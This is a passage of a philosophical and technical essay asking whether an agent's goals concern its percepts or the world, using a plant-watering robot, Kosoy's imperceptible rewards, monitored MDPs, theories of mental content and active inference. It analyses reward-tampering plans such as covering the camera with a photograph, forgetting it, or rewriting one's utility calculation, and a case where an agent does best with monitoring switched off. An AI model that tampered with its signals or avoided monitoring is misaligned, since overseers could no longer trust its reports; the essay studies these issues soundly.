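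The first line is the definition of an expected value, and the second substitutes the definition of u. The third multiplies the probability of each history by the probability of each state given that history to get their joint probability. Summing over histories then gives the expected value of U. Since every policy has the same expected value under both functions, the same policies are best for both.

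The policy appears in P_π(h) but not in P(w | h), because we assumed that, given the history, the policy provides no further information about the plant. This is reasonable because the policy affects the plant only through the robot's actions, which the history lists. If h contained only the percepts, we could not leave the policy out of P(w | h).

So Tyler is right that the translation exists, and Welch's function Q, from the exchange about Dewey's paper, is an example of it. But the argument was supposed to show that the robot values its percepts and not the plant, and u falls far short of supporting that, as a numerical example with the plant shows.

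### The plant with numbers

Suppose that watering leaves the plant alive with probability 0.8. The camera shows green for a living plant and brown for a dead one, and it is right 95% of the time. The robot can instead hang a green photograph over the lens and stop watering. The plant then survives with probability 0.1, and the picture is certain to be green.

If the robot's goal is a green picture, watering scores 0.8 × 0.95 (a living plant that looks alive) plus 0.2 × 0.05 (a dead plant that wrongly looks alive), which is 0.77. Hanging up the photograph scores 1, so the robot does that. If the goal is a living plant, watering scores 0.8 and hanging up the photograph scores 0.1, so the robot waters.

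We can translate the second goal into a function of the history. A green picture after watering means the plant is alive with probability 0.76 / 0.77, or about 0.987. A brown picture after watering might be a camera error, so the plant is still alive with probability 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.174.

| History | Probability, given the plan | u(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Watered, then green | 0.77 | 0.987 |
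| Watered, then brown | 0.23 | 0.174 |
| Hung up the photograph, then green | 1 | 0.1 |

Averaging the first two rows gives 0.8 for watering, as the proof requires, and the photograph still gets 0.1. But u assigns 0.987 to a green picture in one row and 0.1 to a green picture in another, even though the two pictures may match in every pixel. The values differ because the robot got the pictures in different ways, which affects u only because it is evidence about the plant. So u isn't a function of the percept, and the translated goal isn't percept-based.

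No percept-based function can rank watering first if the robot can guarantee itself either picture, green or brown. Suppose the function gives x to a green picture and y to a brown one. Hanging up the green photograph scores x, and watering scores 0.77x + 0.23y, which is higher only if y is greater than x, so the robot would have to prefer brown pictures to green ones. But if it also has a photograph of a dead plant, it can hang that up and score y, which is then higher than the score for watering. Watering's score is a weighted average of x and y, so it can never exceed the larger of the two.

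The entries in the table also depend on what the robot believes about its camera. Suppose the engineer discovers that the camera is right only 80% of the time and corrects the robot's model. A green picture after watering is now worth 0.941, and a brown one is worth 0.5. The robot still wants a living plant, and watering still gives it one with probability 0.8, but u has changed. If u were the robot's real goal, the robot would acquire new values whenever it learned more about its camera. It is simpler to say that U is the goal and u combines that goal with the robot's beliefs.

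Describing the goal in terms of outcomes is simpler here, although Welch thought that talk of outcomes beyond the sensory sequence only adds complexity. To write down U, an engineer needs two numbers, one for a living plant and one for a dead one. To write down u directly, the engineer would need a number for every possible sequence of actions and pictures, would have to calculate each from the chance that the plant is alive, and would have to redo the calculations after every improvement to the model. Similarly, Kosoy (discussed below) notes that the translated reward is more complex, so a general-purpose learning algorithm that doesn't use information about where the reward came from may need much more computation.

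### Expected utility and the agent's later verdict

Tyler counts an agent's knowledge of its own internal state as sense data, and so could still call a memory of watering a percept. In that broad sense, u depends only on percepts.

But "the history" could now mean either the list of what the robot actually did and received or the list in its memory at the end of the month. The translation works for the actual history. If the robot hangs up the photograph, forgets doing so and comes to believe that it watered the plant, it will look at the green picture and calculate that the plant is alive with probability 0.987. Given the actual history, which includes the photograph and the loss of memory, the probability is 0.1.

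JGWeissman warns against a program that chooses whichever action it expects to produce the highest result when it later repeats its calculation using the history then in its memory. The recommended alternative uses the agent's present calculation to evaluate the outcomes it expects from each action.

With the plant robot's numbers, the two programs disagree only about the last of three plans:

| Plan | Chance of a green picture | Chance that the plant is alive | Expected later verdict |
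|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hang up the photograph | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hang up the photograph, forget it and believe that it watered | 1 | 0.1 | 0.987 |

A robot that maximises its expected later verdict chooses the third plan. It doesn't choose the photograph alone, because it would remember hanging it up. A robot that maximises the expected utility of the plant's condition chooses to water, because it predicts that under the third plan the plant will probably die and the robot will then be wrong about it.

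In the first two rows, the expected later verdict equals the chance that the plant is alive, because an agent that remembers everything and revises its beliefs correctly must expect its later estimate to agree, on average, with its present one. The two programs behave alike as long as that condition holds, and differently when the agent can foresee that its later beliefs will be wrong. Engineers who plan for hidden states routinely rely on this condition. They often treat the list of each state's probability as if it were the state itself, and give it a reward equal to the average of the states' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. This doesn't reward wishful thinking if the agent has a correct model of the world and can't tamper with the list.

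JGWeissman adds that an agent might also be able to rewrite its utility calculation to return a large number for any state. The first program would do this if it could, but the second would evaluate the plan with its current calculation, predict that the plant would be no healthier, and have no reason to carry it out.

So if Tyler counts memories as percepts, a robot that values only its percepts should take the third plan, and a robot that values the plant should refuse it. The two robots have the same internal and external sensors but act differently, so the translation can't show that the second robot also values only its percepts.

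Some goals really are about the agent's beliefs, and they differ mathematically from translated state-based goals. If b is the probability that the plant is alive, a translated goal of having a living plant is worth b, so its value rises linearly with b. More generally, the value of a translated goal is always an average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) extends the standard model to cover problems that don't fit this pattern, such as those in which the aim is to reduce uncertainty.

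For instance, an engineer might score the robot by whichever is larger, b or 1 − b. The robot would get 1 for being certain that the plant is alive or certain that it is dead, and 0.5 for having no idea. No assignment of numbers to living and dead plants gives these scores, because a robot with no idea would then score the average of the two certain cases, which is 1. A robot with this goal would expect 0.95 from watering the plant and looking at the picture, but it could get 1 by pulling the plant up and burning it.

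### Goals about what no experiment could reveal

The translation preserves expected utility but changes the Bayesian regret. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents whose reward isn't one of their signals. In one example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually won't see the result when it occurs, and may never see it. Kosoy defines the perceived reward as the expected value of the true reward given the history, as in the translation above, and confirms that the two rewards have the same expected total.

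Regret is the expected utility an agent loses because it has to learn about its environment. We calculate it by subtracting the agent's expected utility from that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the beginning. The regret is Bayesian if we average over the environments that the learning agent thinks possible. If a problem is learnable, there is a way of acting that brings the regret per round as close to zero as we like, provided that the agent cares enough about the distant future.

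Kosoy gives an abstract example, which we can picture as a robot operating two levers on the outside of a sealed greenhouse with a plant inside. One lever makes the plant healthy for the day and the other makes it wilt for the day, and neither does any lasting damage. The robot thinks each lever is equally likely to be the one that makes the plant healthy. It can't see, hear or smell the plant, so it receives the same blank observation whatever it does. A day with a healthy plant is worth 1 and a day with a wilted plant is worth 0. The plant starts in between, so the first day is worth ½. Each day counts for γ times as much as the day before.

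An agent that knew which lever was right would pull it every day and get ½ + γ/(1 − γ), which is 9.5 when γ = 0.9. The robot expects ½ every day whichever lever it pulls, for a total of 5, so its regret is 4.5. But if we translate the goal first, each history is worth exactly ½ per day, because no history contains any evidence about the plant. The best possible total is then 5 even for the reference agent, and the regret is zero. Kosoy explains that this happens because the translated reference agent knows how the observations work but computes the reward as if it did not know the true environment.

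The plant may wilt for years without any loss showing up in u, the translated version of U. We need U to measure how much better the robot could have done for the plant, so we can't discard it after computing u, even though both recommend the same actions.

The greenhouse example also shows that some goals are unlearnable. The robot knows its utility function perfectly and can't make an irreversible mistake, but it still can't improve, because no experiment could reveal which lever is which. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves exactly the same whatever condition the monster is in, or if it doesn't exist.

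More recent, practical work on reinforcement learning reaches a similar conclusion. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that can't always see their rewards. In one case, a human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees any reward, but its task hasn't changed, since the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. They call a problem unsolvable if even one reward can never be observed, because no method can then guarantee that the agent will learn the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes some cases as "hopeless", such as when the rewards are never observable.

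Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm makes the agent try hard to observe each reward, then assume the worst about any it has never managed to observe. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, it rules out going left and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. This pessimism is a rule for acting without evidence, and a designer could have chosen a different one. The agent's goal is still to get the reward, whether or not it can observe it.

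*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a clear example. An agent walks along a row of cells, and the last cell on the right contains a reward. A button turns monitoring on and off. The agent sees its rewards only when monitoring is on, but it is penalized while monitoring is on. The best policy is to go to the last cell with monitoring off, where the agent gets the reward and never observes it. The agent has to press the button at some point to learn this, but after that, monitoring only adds a penalty.

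Kosoy solves the sealed greenhouse problem by changing what counts as a state. Two situations are the same "instrumental state" if the agent's observations would have the same probabilities in both, whatever policy it followed and for however long. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states, so situations in the same state get the same reward. If a situation is empirically indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward must also be the average of theirs.

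According to Kosoy's first theorem, these are exactly the rewards that some experiment can estimate. For every such reward function that is also continuous, there is a procedure that is certain to end and a way of scoring its results so that the average score equals the true reward in the state where the procedure began. For example, suppose the plant robot removes anything hanging over its camera lens, takes one picture, and scores a green picture as 1.056 and a brown one as −0.056. A single picture may mislead the robot, but the average score is 1 for a living plant and 0 for a dead one. The scores lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 to make up for the camera's mistakes.

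An agent with an instrumental reward may have good reasons not to do the experiment. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser with access to a box. Levers on the outside control mechanical arms that can shape scrap metal into paperclips, and opening a shutter lets the agent look in. But while the shutter is open, the arms move chaotically and wreck whatever they have made. To produce paperclips and keep them, the agent must leave the shutter closed most of the time, so it usually can't see them. An agent that valued only the sight of paperclips would keep opening the shutter.

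Even an agent that can see the whole state of the world may have to experiment to discover what that state means for its reward. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the position, colour and size of every ball, but it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier, so it has to weigh a ball to find out whether it has sorted them correctly. For problems of this kind, Kosoy proves that the regret shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient, provided that no mistake is irreversible and the experiments have a bounded average length. The guarantee gets weaker as the experiments take longer.

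The argument about percepts is right on one point. An agent can't learn from experience to serve a goal that depends on a difference no experiment of its own could detect. This ties goals to all the percepts the agent could receive if it went and looked, not only to those it will receive. The phenomenalist's living plant was also tied to possible percepts in this way.

The remaining point also concerns learning, not valuing. Suppose the robot at the sealed greenhouse has a built-in belief, held with probability 0.9, that the left lever is the good one. It will pull that lever every day, and if it is wrong, it will never find out. We might consider this a flaw in the robot, but its goal is still well defined, and it chooses the left lever because it expects that lever to keep the plant healthy.

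Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the agent's history. For any policy and any prior beliefs, it is easy to construct such a reward that makes the policy optimal. Dewey's universal form has the same weakness, as the spinning robot showed. Kosoy therefore suggests that rewards that depend only on the state of the environment are a better model of goal-directed behaviour. If that is right, a defender who rewrites every goal as a function of the history can no longer distinguish an agent that has a goal from one that has none.

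A drawback of this approach is that an engineer who wants a living plant, and thinks in terms of leaves and roots, has to turn that goal into a reward defined by what the robot could observe under every possible course of action. Kosoy discusses a few ways to extend a reward from one description of the world to all the others, but leaves the choice between them to future research.

### Goals about what happens after the percepts stop

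Some people arrange to provide for their children after their own deaths, and a robot might have a reason to do something similar. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. If assassins shoot at that person and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body, its best strategy may be to do so.

Suppose the greenhouse catches fire. If the plant robot opens the sprinklers, the water will destroy the robot, and the plant will survive with probability 0.9. If the robot rolls outside to safety, the plant will survive with probability 0.2. Under a state-based goal, the robot should open the sprinklers, because they give the plant a better chance of surviving. Under a percept-based goal, what the robot should do depends on the value the designer has assigned to receiving no more percepts, not on whether the plant survives.

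Kosoy's formalism assumes that actions and observations continue forever, so it has no natural place for the robot's destruction. One could add a special observation that the robot receives at every step after its death and never before. But then every death leads to the same instrumental state, because the same observation follows whatever happens to the plant. The instrumental reward for being dead is therefore constant, so the robot can't prefer dying with the plant saved to dying with the plant in flames.

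Kosoy considers several ways to make self-sacrifice possible for such an agent. The agent might model itself as a ghost, which keeps receiving observations of the real world but can no longer affect it, although Kosoy calls this a very fragile construct. Or we could go back to rewards that no experiment can detect, with many "dead" states that look the same but have different values. This works easily, but gives up any guarantee that the agent will learn. Finally, the agent could take advice from an outside source that knows how good those states are. Kosoy speculates that people who die for their loved ones or for a greater good are following this kind of advice from their society. On this model, individuals can sacrifice themselves, but the explanation doesn't extend to humanity as a whole, because it has nobody to advise it.

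Histories that end also raise a problem in the theory of AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent. AIXI predicts its future by combining the predictions of a vast collection of programs, some of which stop producing percepts after the first few. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting it instead as ignorance, since some of the programs have stopped making predictions.

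The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the agent scores only the rewards it receives, so it should take action 1.

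The version based on ignorance assumes the worst continuation consistent with the history so far. Since every reward in this environment is either 1 or 2, the worst continuation after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 forever. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should take action 2. The two rules agree if the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then a string of zeros, which gives the same total as being dead.

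Wyeth and Hutter point out that if the missing probability is a chance of death, the designer has to assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. One way is to add up the rewards received before the end, which in effect gives death a value of zero. Their definition also allows other ways of assigning utilities, so a history that ends when the robot opens the sprinklers could have a higher utility than one in which it rolls outside and lives for years.

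They do impose one restriction, that the utility function must be continuous. This means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's value to any desired accuracy. Without this restriction, there may be no best policy. Suppose a fruit is worth 1 − 1/t if the robot picks it on day t. The robot should pick it at some point, since otherwise it gets nothing, but whatever day it chooses, the next day would have been better. A continuous utility function can still depend on what happens to a plant after the robot is destroyed.

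The function that Wyeth and Hutter define still takes only histories, so it can reflect the plant's survival only through the number someone assigns to the history "opened the sprinklers, and then nothing". The translation sets this number, u, to the probability that the plant is alive given that history, which is 0.9. The robot won't be there to check, but it may have good evidence for the figure, from fires it survived or from watching what happened to the plants of other robots that opened the sprinklers.

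## Theories of representation and control

The semantic version of the argument holds that a system that receives only signals can represent only signals. If so, an engineer achieves nothing by telling the robot to read only the "plant" column of its forecasts, because that column also represents only signals. The expected-utility calculations can't be used to rebut this argument, because they assumed that one of the robot's symbols stands for a living plant.

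Philosophers of mind have studied the question mostly through the example of frogs and toads. When a small, dark, moving object crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells fire and the frog's tongue shoots out. If the object is a fly, it reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the retina sends impulses along the optic nerve to those cells. The distality problem is to explain why the firing represents the fly, which is the distal cause, rather than a more proximal cause such as the pattern on the retina. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) restates the problem for machine learning, using a dog instead of a fly.

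Frogs also snap at things that aren't flies, so there is a separate dispute over whether the state means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, distinguishes this dispute from the distality problem. Both sides accept that the state is about an object in front of the animal and disagree only about which property it ascribes to that object. None of these readings supports the argument about goals, which needs the state to be about the retinal pattern. Even if the frog's goal were to catch small, dark, moving things, its success would still depend on what happened outside the frog.

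It also needs a reason to stop at the retinal pattern, or at the picture in the robot's case. Light from the plant charges the camera's sensor, the sensor produces voltages, a chip turns the voltages into an image file, and the file changes the numbers in the robot's planning program. The picture is therefore an earlier step in the chain than the program's numbers. Anyone who says that the robot can represent the picture but not the plant has to explain how it can represent that earlier step and why it can't represent the ones before it.

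### Four theories of what the frog's state is about

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the case of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat, to show why this fails. On this theory, her belief means "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. The theory also doesn't determine whether the frog's cells represent the fly or the retinal pattern, since both cause the cells to fire. Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* argues that theories relying on information alone pick out the wrong link in the causal chain as what a state represents.

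Most theorists therefore add the idea of a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood. Likewise, a state could have the function of indicating flies and still occur when there is no fly.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, then raised a difficulty for this proposal using marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Their tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that their magnets misrepresented where the safe sediment was, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

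Dretske thought that an animal with several ways of detecting the same object was better able to represent the object itself. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that goes into the same state whether it hears a rattlesnake or sees one. Because either the sound or the sight can produce the state, it can't be about just one of them. The rat can also learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, so no fixed list of signals like "this sound or that sight" will give the meaning of the state over the rat's lifetime. The main objection is that this makes learning a condition of representing anything definite, although some perceptual systems seem to be innate. On this proposal, the plant robot resembles the bacterium if it has only a camera. If it could also weigh the pot, probe the soil and learn further ways to check on the plant, its state would be much harder to describe as being about pictures.

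Ruth Millikan instead determines what a signal represents by looking at the system that uses it. In the frog, the visual system produces a signal and the prey-catching system responds to it. Millikan asks what had to be present when this response helped the frog's ancestors survive. Food had to be present, because retinal images could not have nourished them. On this theory, the signal therefore represents something outside the frog, even if the frog can detect it only by sight.

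Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an example about imaginary creatures called the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation causes some of them to go into a new brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But if we plant a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu will run towards it. Millikan accepts that her theory has this consequence, and replies that what a state represents can differ from what triggers it. For example, a tortoise can think that there is food ahead even though nutritional value is invisible.

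Pietroski describes the kimu as wanting to see red, which is a percept-based goal. Agents can have such goals, so a theory of content shouldn't interpret every such goal as a concern about predators.

Karen Neander says that a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system responds to objects by responding to patterns of light, and in such cases, Neander says, the state represents the more distant thing, the object. The frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value as such, so on this theory the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". Frogs can still make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

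Peter Schulte found a counterexample to Neander's rule. Suppose that an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and that toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The toad's eyes then respond to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so the rule implies that the toad sees the insect as rich in potassium. Neander wanted to exclude such hidden properties. The objection is good, but it doesn't support the view that the toad represents its own retina.

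The remaining theory starts from perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the signals from it change. A tennis ball flying towards you seems to stay the same size, although its image on your retina grows. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge uses constancies to distinguish perceiving the world from merely registering stimulation. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, builds them into a theory of Neander's type. In one of his examples, the same cells in a toad's brain respond to an object one centimetre high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or 32. No single retinal pattern is present every time, so the object seems to be the only possible normal cause of the response.

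### The dispute over constancy

Garson answered that Schulte had rediscovered a special case of Dretske's idea. A constancy mechanism turns many different signals into one state, but so does a rat's ability to recognise a snake by sight or sound. Schulte also has to rule out the reading on which the toad's state is about "this retinal pattern or that one or that one", so he stipulates that a state represents its least disjunctive normal cause. Garson thinks this rule is plausible but ad hoc, and that Dretske's appeal to learning excludes the disjunctive reading without it. Schulte replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that these criticisms are mistaken and that Dretske's solution isn't viable.

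A more damaging objection to Schulte concerns how constancy works. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, imagines a simple visual system that treats the brightest region in view as white. Suppose it looks at a white card, which reflects all the light that reaches it, and a grey card, which reflects half. In even lighting, the white card reflects twice as much light as the grey one, however bright the room is, so the system gets the colours right. But if 3 units of light fall on the white card and 9 on the grey, the white card reflects 3 units and the grey card 4.5, so the system treats the grey card as white.

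This system has colour constancy, at least in even lighting. But every time it has correctly seen white, the card was white and the light from the card was the brightest light reaching the eye. Because the second condition is a fact about the incoming signal, Balthazar concludes that the system has the function of responding to the light just as much as to the card. Schulte's rule against disjunctions doesn't obviously avoid this conclusion, because "the brightest region" isn't a list of alternatives.

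This is the best material in the literature for defending the semantic version. A defender could add that the system's state follows the light even when the card is a different colour. But if the state represents the light, the system was right about the grey card, just as Joan was right about the fox, and there would be no illusion to explain. Balthazar takes it as a fact that vision generally represents distal objects, and criticises Schulte for failing to account for it.

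*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) argues that biology can't settle what an animal's internal states represent. Scientists have variously described the same cell in the moth's ear as responding to bat calls, to the risk of a bat attack, and to ultrasound. Philosophers who try to draw a single answer from such studies tend to rely on the theory they are testing. For example, Neander infers from work on toads that the toad's state represents a worm-like stimulus and not prey. That inference works only if a state must be causally sensitive to what it represents, which is part of Neander's theory.

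Another option is Frances Egan's view that the content of a state depends on the interests of the researchers who describe it. If she is right, nobody could prove that a robot really represents plants. According to the semantic version, the robot must represent only pictures, but nobody could prove that either.

The robot has no ancestors, so a theory that relied only on natural selection would leave it with no content at all. Most of these theorists also allow learning to supply functions, and Nicholas Shea, whose theory descends from Millikan's, allows design to do so. (Whether a language model trained only on text can refer to anything else is a separate question.)

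### What a desire or a reward is about

All the theories so far concern states that describe the world. David Papineau begins with desires and holds that a desire is for the effect that made natural selection or learning favour it. Hunger persisted because it led our ancestors to get food, so it is a desire for food.

Critics point to desires with no such history, such as a man's wish to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Papineau can reply that the man has combined concepts that got their meanings in other desires. Deciding which of a desire's effects counts is harder. A desire for food also leads to chewing, the absorption of nutrients and, eventually, more offspring. Papineau picks the most immediate effect that a functional analysis would treat as a unit, but whether this leaves only one candidate is controversial.

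The same uncertainty arises if a robot is trained with rewards for green pictures and, during training, the picture is green exactly when the plant is alive. Learning favours the robot's habits because they lead to green pictures, but those habits also lead to living plants. Under Papineau's theory, it is unclear which of the two the robot wants, and the theory doesn't imply that the robot must want the picture.

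Reward signals seem to favour the argument more than pictures do, because standard reinforcement learning defines the agent's task as collecting reward. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that this definition treats one number as both a teaching signal and the agent's goal. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese, which produces a reward of 1. If the mouse expected no reward, a standard learning algorithm raises the value assigned to the sound, because the reward was 1 higher than expected. The reward is used here as a teaching signal, and it is a further assumption that the mouse is also after the reward.

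De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that reward is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to maximise. The proposal compares this to depth perception, in which we use signals from the retina to judge how far away a tree is, not to judge the state of the retina. Such an agent has no reason to manufacture reward for itself, because it would only be giving itself misleading evidence. The mathematics of learning hardly changes. Under standard assumptions, the agent's estimates still converge on the right values if the reward signal is right on average. They don't converge on the right values if, for example, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

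De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. For example, we could explain the psychology of Kurt, a man who pursues holiness, even if holiness didn't exist. So although the proposal shows that an agent can learn entirely from reward signals without having those signals as its goal, it doesn't show that anyone's goals are about plants or children.

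### Perceptual control theory

The title of a 1973 book by William Powers, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, sounds like a statement of the argument. Powers, who had trained in physics, thought that psychologists were wrong to treat behaviour as a response to stimuli. On his theory, an organism compares a perceptual signal p with an internal reference value r and acts to reduce the difference. If a is the effect of the action, d the effect of everything else in the environment, and G the strength of the response, the loop is

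a = G(r − p)

p = a + d

and solving for p gives

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

When G is large, p stays close to r whatever the environment does. Suppose a heater with a thermometer has an r of 20 degrees and a G of 99. If the weather alone would keep the room at 5 degrees, the heater adds 14.85 degrees and the thermometer reads 19.85. If the weather would keep it at 15 degrees, the heater adds 4.95 degrees and the thermometer reads 19.95. The heater's output falls by two thirds between the two cases, but the reading changes by only a tenth of a degree. Powers meant this when he said that organisms control their perceptions and not their actions.

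Suppose a lamp next to the thermometer makes it read 4 degrees too high. When the weather is at 5 degrees, the thermometer reads 19.89 but the room is at 15.89. The loop keeps the reading steady while the room gets cold. The theory is therefore correct as a claim about mechanism, because a feedback loop can correct only errors that affect its signal.

We still can't tell from the loop what the heater values, if it values anything. The heater never compares a plan to warm the room with a plan to warm the thermometer, so it can't prefer one to the other. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes what happens if a thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns the air conditioner up, which makes the room colder still. The thermostat then gets neither the warm room nor the reading it is set for, so it would be odd to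 conclude that it had wanted the reading all along.

Powers answers the objection that people care about more than sensations by including more than sensations among perceptions. In his theory, control loops form a hierarchy in which higher loops set reference values for lower ones, and the perceptions they control range from brightness and warmth to relationships and principles at the upper levels. He used the term "controlled quantity" for the thing in the environment that corresponds to a perceptual signal and that the loop keeps steady. In this broad sense of perception, a mother controls her perception that her son is safe, normally by keeping him safe.

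Powers's account of imagination makes it hard to treat the perceptual signal as the goal. He suggested that when we imagine something, the reference value feeds back into the loop as if it were a perception, so the signal matches the reference without any change in the world. If a matching signal were all we wanted, we could satisfy any desire by imagining its fulfilment. A defender of that view can reply that someone who imagines a meal will still have other signals of hunger, but this reply doesn't work for the wish that a friend in another country will recover.

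### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which perception and action both reduce a kind of surprise. It writes a goal as a probability distribution. In Levine's version, the distribution g says which observations the agent would like to receive, and a higher probability means a stronger preference. A creature whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C will find cold surprising and put on a coat. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, and picks a plan with a low score. For a single observation x and a hidden state z, the score is

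E[−log g(x)] − I(z; x)

The first term is high if the agent expects observations it doesn't want. The second is the amount of information about z that the agent expects to get from x.

Levine points out that the first term is the negative of expected utility, for a utility function equal to log g(x). This function depends only on observations, so the agent's goal is percept-based, apart from the value it places on information. But the goal is percept-based because of the choice of g, and Levine also describes a conventional utility maximiser whose utility function can take hidden states as input.

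Researchers who work on active inference also use a version with preferences over hidden states. To compare the two, it helps to rewrite the score. The information term equals the agent's total uncertainty about x minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew z, so the score is the same as

KL(Q(x) ‖ g(x)) + H(x | z)

Here Q(x) is the agent's prediction for the observation, KL measures how far this prediction departs from the preferred distribution, and H(x | z) is the remaining uncertainty. For preferences over hidden states, we replace the first term with KL(Q(z) ‖ c(z)), where c is the agent's preferred distribution over states of the world.

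We can apply both versions to the earlier example with the 95% accurate camera, in which the plant survives with probability 0.8 if the robot waters it and 0.1 if the robot hangs up the photograph. Suppose the robot's preferred probability is 0.9, for a green picture in one version and for a living plant in the other. The scores below use natural logarithms, and lower is better.

| Plan | Preferences over pictures | Preferences over the plant's condition |
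|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.270 | 0.243 |
| Hang up the photograph | 0.105 | 1.758 |

The robot hangs the photograph in the first version and waters the plant in the second, so active inference does not itself require the goal to be about observations.

The first version can wrongly suggest that the robot cares about the plant if its preference for green is weak. If g gives a green picture a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, watering scores 0.211 and the photograph 0.357, so the robot waters. It does so only because a picture of the real plant gives it information that a picture of the photograph doesn't.

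Defenders of active inference face a similar objection, that an agent which avoids surprise should shut itself in a dark, quiet room, where it can predict everything. Their standard reply is that the goal distribution and the information term give the agent reasons to go out. This is a good reply to the dark room problem, but it doesn't solve the problem of the photograph, because the robot in the first column has both a goal distribution and an information term.

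The difference between the two versions also affects how to understand an agent that returns to a place because its signals mislead it. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to meet three bodily needs to stay "alive". The simulation tracks the true state of the agent's body and surroundings, but the agent receives only a limited set of observations. The design resembles experiments in which zebrafish return to a place where they were given cocaine, which has no nutritional value.

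Solms and colleagues predict that the agent will behave similarly if a place still produces the signals that used to come before a need was met, but no longer meets that need. The agent will infer that it has a chance to reduce the need, and will keep going back until the need has grown enough to outweigh the misleading signals. The researchers themselves are interested in whether such an agent would have feelings.

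Solms and colleagues explain the agent's return visits as the result of a false belief about its body. On that explanation, the visits aren't evidence that the agent wants the signals themselves. Someone who keeps putting coins into a broken vending machine wants a drink, not the sound of the coins dropping. The agent's eventual departure doesn't show whether it cares only about signals either, because a growing need also produces signals, and an agent that cared only about signals might leave to get rid of those.

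A better test would be to correct the agent's model so that it predicts the place will produce the pleasant signals but leave the need unmet. An agent with preferences over the state of its body should then stop going there at once, before the need grows, while one with preferences over the signals should keep going until other signals get bad enough. Solms and colleagues describe the preferences as a distribution over the bodily states that the agent tries to maintain, which suggests that their agent would stop. If a programmer had written the same preferences over sensor readings, the agent would have a reason to keep going back even though it knew the place didn't meet its need.

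## Experiments on whether people value outcomes or the perception of them

A programmer can look up whether an artificial agent's preferences are about its body or its sensor readings, but psychologists have to infer what people want from what they choose. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the method with an example. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly very attentive to her coworker Frank, who is rich but homely. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. When her father sends her two tickets, she walks past Frank and invites John. Frank can now tell that she wanted the concert, because she dropped him once she could go without him. Similarly, an experimenter can give people a pleasant perception without the outcome that normally produces it, and see whether they still pursue the outcome.

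Most of these experiments were designed to test egoism, which is different from the claim that people value only their perceptions. A man who wants to be rich, and wouldn't be satisfied with a forged bank statement, is an egoist, but his goal is about the state of the world. The experiments are relevant to the claim about perceptions only when the selfish motive is a desire for some experience, such as relief from distress or the pleasure of having been kind.

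### Leaving Elaine behind

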